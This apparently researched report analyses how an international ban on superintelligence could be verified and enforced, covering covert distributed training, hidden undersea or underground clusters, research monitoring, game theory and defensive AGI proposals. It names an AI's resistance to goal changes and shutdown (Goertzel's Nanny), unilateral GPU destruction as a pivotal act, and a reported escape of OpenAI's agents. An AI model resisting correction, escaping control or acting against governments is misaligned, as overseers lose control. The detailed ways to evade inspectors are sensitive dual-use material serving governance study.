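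The smallest illegal runs are much harder to find. The MIRI draft bans runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, and Rahman estimates that two sites with 16 H100s each could reach that within about two years. Parshall's method would require about 91,000 inspections a year if two such sites were hidden among 235,000. Random inspections could therefore catch a project on the scale of today's leading models but would probably miss one just over the limit.

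Parshall also assumes that the meter readings are accurate, that the violator has no private power supply, and that inspectors find the chips every time they visit a hidden site. Those assumptions fit a government policing its own companies, but a government that was itself violating the ban could falsify its utilities' records.

### Training spread over many small sites

Parshall's estimates build on a simulator that Rahman developed at MIRI to study distributed training. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which takes extremely fast connections. In the newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second is enough. Rahman simulated a cheat who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and trains for up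 to two years:

| Size of the run | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The cost rises steeply because combining many copies wastes work, and because small sites can hold only small models, which gain less and less from further training. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. With connections ten times as fast and some changes to the simulator, Parshall needed only about 300 sites for a run of that size.

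The estimates are more reliable for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be about twice as large, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large.

In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an extra limit on memory. The treaty would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old rule, a cheat could have used 50 older A100 chips, which together compute no faster than 16 H100s but have three times the memory. MIRI said the change would nearly double a cheat's costs, but Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The memory limit would do little about the cheapest violation, because the two sites in Rahman's 10^24 FLOP run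 use 16 H100s each, which is within both limits.

Internet monitoring would not help much either, because the sites' traffic is encrypted and, at under 40 megabits a second, would not stand out from a household's. Rahman expects more from chip registries, and from whistleblowers because hundreds of sites need many technicians, but rates whistleblowers as weak against a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect large training runs if distributed training keeps improving.

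### Watching the researchers

Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the ban to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is half the size of a cluster that anyone could legally own unregistered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

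Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- **Covert projects (8 mechanisms).** These include whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- **Declared organisations (12).** AI companies and similar organisations would accept measures such as resident auditors, automated review of their code and checks on research before publication.
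- **Declared chips (5).** Inspectors would check training runs for new methods and use automated filters to detect people asking AI models to do banned research.
- **Non-proliferation (3).** Governments would try to stop AI models that can do research, and the methods behind them, from spreading.

Five of the 28, including the whole non-proliferation group, aren't verification in the usual sense. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. One model is the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review, which can protect trade secrets by showing inspectors only suspicious results.

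Checking new training methods could also limit the damage from research that inspectors miss. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to use the algorithm at scale. Since inspectors would be reviewing the code that runs on large clusters, the team would have to build a hidden one or give up on using the algorithm at scale.

These methods work better while research depends on people. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers who matter, which is few enough to monitor. AI models can't be interviewed about their past work in the same way, and anyone with the weights can copy them. Once AI can do the research by itself, a secret project needs only chips, and far fewer people could report it. Given how much AI already speeds up work at Anthropic, research may come to depend less on people before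 a treaty could take effect.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear treaties have used many of these methods for decades. Rahman points to the United States and Russia, which from 2011 could inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors visited declared sites, so this is a better precedent for checking known data centres than for finding secret ones.

Inspectors at declared sites have caught at least one important violation. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused the agency's requests for further inspections, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

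Undeclared sites have been the greater weakness. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities, and inspectors did not learn how large it was until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Those agencies can also raise false alarms, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

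The usual remedy is a right to challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of undeclared places. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China this right, but it is useful only if governments are willing to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

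Hidden AI chips may be harder to find than a hidden enrichment plant. Scher and Thiergart point out that nuclear work can leave radioactive traces, whereas AI chips look much like other computers from a distance.

### What works today

A ban that began now would have to rely mainly on people, cameras and satellites:

| Task | Available now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Inspectors at factories, shipping records | Tamper-proof chips that refuse banned work |
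| Find existing chips | Declarations, sales records, physical counts | Chips that securely report their location |
| Check declared chips | Resident inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Secure activity records, full network taps, power meters proven in real data centres |
| Find hidden sites | Satellites, electricity records, intelligence, challenge inspections | Reliable detection of small, disguised sites |
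| Watch researchers | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants | Automated code review that a cheat can't fool |

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre and count the chips doesn't need them to transmit their location. Such access would be politically difficult, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites. One way to reduce that intrusion is to attach a secure processor to each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 they estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

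### A covert project of 100,000 chips

Suppose a government signs the ban and secretly assembles 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would exceed the ban's training limit within hours and reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months. To prevent any illegal training, inspectors would have to find the cluster before it was switched on.

If inspectors were watching the factories, the government would need to take the chips from existing stock. Counting chips would not rule the project out, because a hundred thousand is only 0.5 per cent of the world total and a tenth of the million or so that might remain untraced. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.5 billion. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending, but a government could do so more easily, especially if it had set the chips aside before signing.

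Power use and cooling would reveal the project if it were in an ordinary building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that a cluster of this size needs 150 to 200 megawatts. On Parshall's assumption, only a factory that used at least 750 megawatts could conceal it. A government would more likely build its own power supply and put the chips underground, inside an industrial complex, or under the sea.

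Teague and colleagues examined the undersea option in detail. It would take 75 to 100 sealed pods, each nearly as powerful as the largest that companies have announced. Once running, the pods would be hard to detect. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would usually disperse the heat before it showed at the surface, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, often inside the country's territorial waters.

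Building and maintaining them would be much more conspicuous. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and satellites can track them. Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training about every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and many repairs need a technician on site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would probably prefer a disguised or underground site on land, where repairs are easier and construction attracts less attention.

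The government could instead divide the chips among 6,250 sites with 16 chips each. If those sites were hidden among as many possible hosts as Parshall found in the United States, fewer than 60 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. Splitting up the cluster would therefore be a poor choice, unless the government could keep inspectors away or warn the sites of inspections in advance.

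A single concealed site on land is the most serious threat. Intelligence agencies would have the best chance of finding it, through satellite images of the construction, intercepted communications or an informant. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and a covert project would also need builders and technicians. If the government had finished the site before the treaty took effect, inspectors would have no construction to observe and would depend mostly on informants and records of where the chips went.

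## How a ban would be enforced, and whether states would accept one

Once inspectors find a violation, other states have to make the violator stop. Articles XI and XII of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted describe steps for doing this, from a written complaint to military action.

### From a complaint to military action

A state that suspected another of cheating would notify that state, the Executive Council and the Director-General. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused would then have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, far too few for a random search, so the accuser would need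 a good idea of where to look.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres.

But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself.

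Article XII gets around this veto by letting any member state act alone. The state needs credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. It must first use milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. Any force has to be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government. The state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

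Scher and colleagues justify the use of force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to responding to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state strike first. A treaty also binds only its members, so a country that never joined would have made no promise not to retaliate. Similar agreements usually don't mention force, but Scher and colleagues include it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better and clear limits make abuse harder.

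Their main precedent is Iran's nuclear programme. After the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran accepted limits on the programme in 2015 in return for the removal of most sanctions. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer virus to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. The conflict was still unresolved fifteen months later, when President Donald Trump defended the US-Israeli campaign at the UN and threatened to annihilate Iran if there was no peace deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026).

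Iran also had no nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a nuclear war, so the threat of a strike is much less believable between the two countries whose compliance matters most. If one of them cheated, the most likely penalty is that the other would start building AGI too.

### Leaving the treaty, or never joining

Article XV lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it has to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other states can still take Protective Actions against it.

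A state that leaves an AI treaty because it wants to build superintelligence has little reason to disarm first. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. An AI project could move much faster, since a large cluster can exceed the AI treaty's training limit within hours.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or states could put their main data centres in third countries. The strongest option is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that the treaty tries to preserve.

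Countries that never join a ban are also a threat. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressuring those that refuse with export controls and sanctions. Export controls should work well against newcomers because few companies make advanced chips, but they can't remove chips a country already has.

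### How the limits weaken over time

Enforcement also becomes harder as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one H100 chip could do what 16 could do at the start. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would have to cover ordinary home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

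This is why the treaty restricts research as well as training. The slower algorithms improve, the longer the cluster limit remains useful:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 15 years |
| 1.1-fold | 29 years |

A ban could last decades without lowering its compute limits only if algorithmic progress almost stopped. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods and make the limits irrelevant. So how long a ban lasts depends largely on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

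Scher and colleagues also assume that the halt begins before AI can automate AI research, because a model that did much of this work might find algorithms good enough to make up for the limits on hardware. In 2025 they cited forecasts that AI research would be automated between 2028 and 2033.

Evidence from late 2026 makes this assumption doubtful. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed. If algorithms in general improved at twice the historical rate, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year, and one chip could do the work of 16 after about 15 months. This is a pessimistic case, because METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up was far smaller and AI still can't do all of the research on algorithms. But AI already does enough of that research that a treaty signed now would need rules on the use of existing models from its first day.

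### When a state would rather stop

States would also have to want a ban. MIRI describes the difficulty as a coordination problem because AI has real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, even though nobody benefits from a machine that goes rogue.

A simple game shows when this problem can be solved. Two states each decide whether to stop or to build superintelligence. If either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each of them L. If there is no catastrophe, a state that builds alone gains W and its rival loses W. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. A state's expected results are:

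| | The other state stops | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 0 | −pL − (1 − p)W |
| **It builds** | (1 − p)W − pL | −pL |

If the other state builds, building is always better, because the danger exists anyway and a state that stops also risks losing the race. This assumes that a second project adds no danger. In reality it would, which is a reason to stop even then. If the other state stops, stopping is better only when pL is greater than (1 − p)W, where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is how bad a catastrophe would be, and W is how good victory would be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state then prefers to stop when it puts the risk above 10 per cent.

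Below 10 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Above 10 per cent, it is what game theorists call a stag hunt: each state wants to stop, provided it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence it needs is (1 − p)W / pL:

| Risk of catastrophe, as the state sees it | Confidence it needs that the other will stop |
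|---|---|
| 5% | Builds even if certain |
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

If both states fear a catastrophe, inspections only have to reassure each that the other is complying, and imperfect inspections may be good enough. If one of them doesn't, the treaty has to deter cheating. If others would catch and stop a secret project with probability d, the penalty must be more than (1 − d)/d times what the cheat would gain by succeeding. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain when the chance of getting caught is 50 per cent, and be more than nine times the gain when the chance is 10 per cent. It is hard to see how anyone could impose a penalty that large on a superpower.

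Whether states would accept a ban depends on how great their leaders think the risk is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. In a 2023 survey they cite, researchers estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Of those who responded, 38 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more, but most put it lower.

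The game also leaves out small violations. An AI model slightly above the limit could bring commercial or military gains at little extra risk, so even a government that feared superintelligence might be tempted to build one. If several governments did so, they could get close to superintelligence without any of them having decided to build it.

### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would cause human extinction, whoever builds it. If they are right, p is close to 1 and nobody would win a race to build it. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is presented as an illustration written by non-policymakers.

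Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, relies on the weaker premise that nobody has a technical solution in sight and that research on controlling AI is falling behind research on making it more capable. Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because so few companies supply advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space. But he warns that it may be enforceable for only a few years, as better algorithms and smaller chips reduce what a developer needs.

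The essay is a guest post by Miotti, the founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI. It appeared on 24 June 2026 in *Persuasion*, the online magazine that carries the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's column.

Miotti argues that rivals can cooperate, pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain much of that record, so it is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems. Nuclear treaties also failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, and a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building it.

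In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, organised an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement. Countries could start these measures without a treaty.

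The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a halt. Axios reported that the project's plan would have companies in several countries scale up under verification, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Objections and replies

**A ban would give up benefits of AI.** Scher and colleagues accept this, and also list damage to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's technological lead as drawbacks. But they say current models and specialised uses, including medical ones, would stay legal. That reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because a more general AI might cure diseases that today's tools cannot.

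The size of the loss depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would lift the ban once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed on a method for superintelligence. Some critics think a short pause could be enough because AI could do this research. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs might not be capable or trustworthy enough to do it.

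Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article, recommends regulation and better security instead of a ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that regulators, like companies, don't know how to align a superintelligence, and that a licence would be meaningless if nobody could tell which systems were safe. This is a good argument against relying on licences for superintelligence, but a poor one for weaker systems, whose dangers people can test for and often repair.

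**Only law-abiding countries and companies would stop.** The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* reports the related worry that a ban would push research underground, where nobody would regulate it. Supporters answer that violators would endanger themselves as well as everyone else. That argument would deter only governments that already believe the risk is high. Deterring the rest would require detecting and punishing violations. A secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than an open race, so it would probably progress more slowly.

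To enforce a ban, governments would register computing hardware, monitor researchers and forbid some publications, and an authoritarian government could misuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to build superintelligence would be worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people control of the most powerful technology in the world. As safeguards against misuse of the ban, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries.

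How well this reply works depends on the research restrictions. Monitoring large data centres needn't affect most people. But if algorithms kept improving until a home computer was dangerous, governments would have to choose between monitoring private homes and giving up the ban.

**It is too early.** Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared worrying about how to control superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so the limits have to come early. AI's progress since 2024, including its growing role in AI research, has made LeCun's objection much weaker. But if he is right that language models are the wrong path, a treaty could still run into trouble, because a successful alternative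 might not need the large training runs that inspectors would look for.

### Where governments stand

No major government supports a ban. The British government declined to back Sobel's bill, although more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Weaker international controls have much wider support than a ban. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification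 and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution could later administer a ban, but the signatories did not ask for one.

Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised not to hold back a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that Trump had already called the existential threat a "hoax".

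His administration restricts AI at home. Miotti describes an executive order on voluntary reviews before release, and export controls that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. But the US government keeps control of every decision under these measures, whereas a treaty would give China a veto. In the game, reassurance about China's behaviour also wouldn't change the choice of a president who thinks the risk is a hoax.

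Despite the speech, the United States and China have begun to talk. After a summit in September, they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

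These steps resemble the early part of the path that MIRI suggests, which starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The path then adds secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and only later verified limits on training. The two governments have a channel but no verified limits on training, and neither has publicly accepted the idea of stopping. MIRI expects that a crisis or near miss could change this quickly. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was such a near miss, but so far it has led to calls for testing and cooperation, not a halt.

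Other countries might also object to a treaty that put two governments in charge. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, according to the Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). The treaty would forbid that model if it needed more than 10^24 FLOP. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. A treaty that gave such countries a say in its decisions might attract more members, but it would be harder to change quickly.

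### Where the companies stand

The leading companies now favour slower progress, but not a ban. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. Amodei wanted independent auditors and global cooperation on rules, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears overblown.

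AI companies' support for a slowdown depends on their rivals slowing down too, since a company that slows down alone loses ground. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though the companies say they want one.

Anthropic's policy shows how strong this pressure is. The company used to promise that it would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Seven months later, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic sees the race as a stag hunt, in which it is willing to stop with the others but not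 alone. But it would probably have acted much the same way if it only wanted to keep its place in the race, and only a binding agreement would show which motive it had.

So far, there is no international ban on AGI. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something goes seriously wrong. A company could keep both promises and still build its next model as fast as it can.

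## What a defensive AGI would do, and whether it could be trusted

A ban needs the consent of governments, and no major government supports one. Without a ban, the makers of a defensive AGI might still achieve the same goal by assigning it to prevent anyone else from creating or using a dangerous AI system. If it succeeded everywhere, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as an authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

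A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom describes a machine that people would hardly notice, because it would enforce only a few background conditions such as security. A singleton's main attraction is that it could solve problems, including arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve.

A singleton is dangerous because nothing outside it can correct it. If one state adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it, and better-run societies can inspire reform. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance could make it permanent.

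### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed that an AI Nanny should hold this kind of power, but only temporarily. The Nanny would have five features:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings
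- a design that chooses actions by calculating which will best achieve an explicit set of goals
- a particular set of goals, programmed in advance

Turchin and colleagues list only the first four in their summary, but most of the safety depends on the fifth. Goertzel's Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent technologies that threatened its other goals. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions, and within 200 years it would cede control to a more intelligent AI.

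Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human institutions can't monitor it. He admits the idea of a Nanny is "odious" but says the same of government. He also assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that is reliably good for people.

The Nanny's intelligence is less modest than it sounds. Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, and humans may be unable to supervise a system that much more intelligent than they are.

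### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers have considered whether one decisive action could replace two centuries of supervision. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an event that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome much more likely.

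Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. Most achievements, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, don't solve alignment and change only the other cards. A pivotal act stops the dealing or makes most of the remaining aces red.

A defensive AGI could prevent every hostile superintelligence, at least for a time. It could also improve the odds of a safe outcome without restraining anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, it runs simulations of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would have about 27 years of thinking time per day, perhaps enough to solve alignment before a rival built something dangerous.

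Yudkowsky usually illustrates a pivotal act with an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes. He doubts that a weak, safe system could perform any such act, because if one were that easy, people could probably do it themselves. But the main obstacle to switching off the world's large clusters is political. Inspectors could do it under a treaty, and an AGI would have to either win governments' consent or act without it.

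Others doubt that the world needs a single decisive event. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one commenter expects developers to want alignment more as AI grows more powerful, because aligned systems may perform better and alignment tools may help design competitive products. The commenter doesn't claim this incentive would be enough. It wouldn't stop a developer who wanted an AI to pursue a harmful goal.

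### The task from start to finish

A defensive AGI would first have to find rival projects. Like human inspectors, it would have trouble telling a disguised cluster from any other large user of electricity, but it could search far more thoroughly. It could read every utility record, and its robots could make the 91,000 inspections a year that Parshall's method requires for catching the smallest illegal training runs. As algorithms improved, it would also have to search home computers.

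A defensive AGI would have to catch almost every dangerous project. If it catches each one with probability c, the chance that it catches all n projects is c^n. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of catching all of a thousand projects is about 37 per cent.

How a defensive AGI would stop a project depends on whether it is proactive or reactive, in Dewey's terms. A proactive system can intervene early and gently, for instance by disabling a project's chips, but it has to act on suspicion. A reactive system interferes less, because it leaves other AIs alone until one becomes dangerous. But it then has to defeat an AI that may be rapidly improving, which would be hard for a system that isn't allowed to improve itself.

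Acting on suspicion would produce many false alarms. Suppose a proactive system checks a million computing projects a year, of which ten are dangerous, and judges 99.9 per cent of them correctly. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless projects, which would make up 99 per cent of its targets. People could review a thousand cases a year if the dangerous projects developed slowly enough to allow it.

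The system would also have to avoid improving itself. Turchin and colleagues suggested building it from opaque neural networks, which it could not easily redesign, and making it too large to escape onto the internet. Neither safeguard looks strong now. Today's leading models are opaque, yet they already speed up research on their successors. Their weights are files that anyone with access can copy. A rule against self-improvement would also have to forbid the system from building a smarter machine or quietly acquiring more chips.

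If the Nanny obeyed that rule, its abilities would stay nearly fixed, and rivals could catch up unless it kept all other AI below its own level for up to 200 years. The people it supervised would also be using AI, which Goertzel overlooks when he expects the Nanny to supervise them as easily as a person supervises a room full of chimps.

Accepting correction conflicts with some of the Nanny's other instructions. It would listen to people who thought it was misreading its goals, but it would resist changes to the goals themselves. This would protect it from intruders, but it would also obstruct makers who realised they had chosen the wrong goals. The Nanny is also instructed to prevent technologies that threaten its goals, which might include a device for switching it off. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody can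 undo it.

Finally, the system would have to give up power. Goertzel's Nanny hands control to a more intelligent AI instead of returning it to people. Until then, it has to suppress research that could produce a dangerous superintelligence but permit research that could produce a safe one, and nobody yet knows how to tell the two apart. If no safe successor existed after 200 years, Goertzel would consider launching the Nanny again. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that prevents superintelligence permanently.

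The makers might not want to give up power either. They could add a secret override that made the system obey only them. Goertzel thinks fear would discourage this, because others might capture and torture developers they suspected of doing it. His better suggestion is to develop the system through an open, international and democratic process.

### Four levels of capability

A defensive system need not be as intelligent as Goertzel's. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels:

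| Level | What the system is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI | People must first agree on the ban or impose it |
| 2 | A large AI built by an international project, which relies on stored knowledge and models more than on flexible reasoning | It may fail against methods it has never seen |
| 3 | "AI police", a net of narrow AIs that watch for self-improving AI and other dangers | A rival could exploit gaps between them |
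| 4 | A superintelligence like Goertzel's Nanny | Its makers could not overpower it |

(As another option at level 2, they mention a simulated human mind acting as world governor.)

Level 1 is close to the verification system a treaty would need, with more of the work automated. It could find violations, but people would still decide what to do about them. At level 4, Turchin and colleagues see the same control problems as with any other very powerful AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks" system in between, strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

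Nobody has shown that such a middle range exists. If it does exist, it moves over time, because a system that could restrain the AI projects of 2026 might be unable to restrain those of 2030. The system's operators would have to keep upgrading it, and each upgrade would bring it closer to level 4.

### Whether it requires solving alignment first

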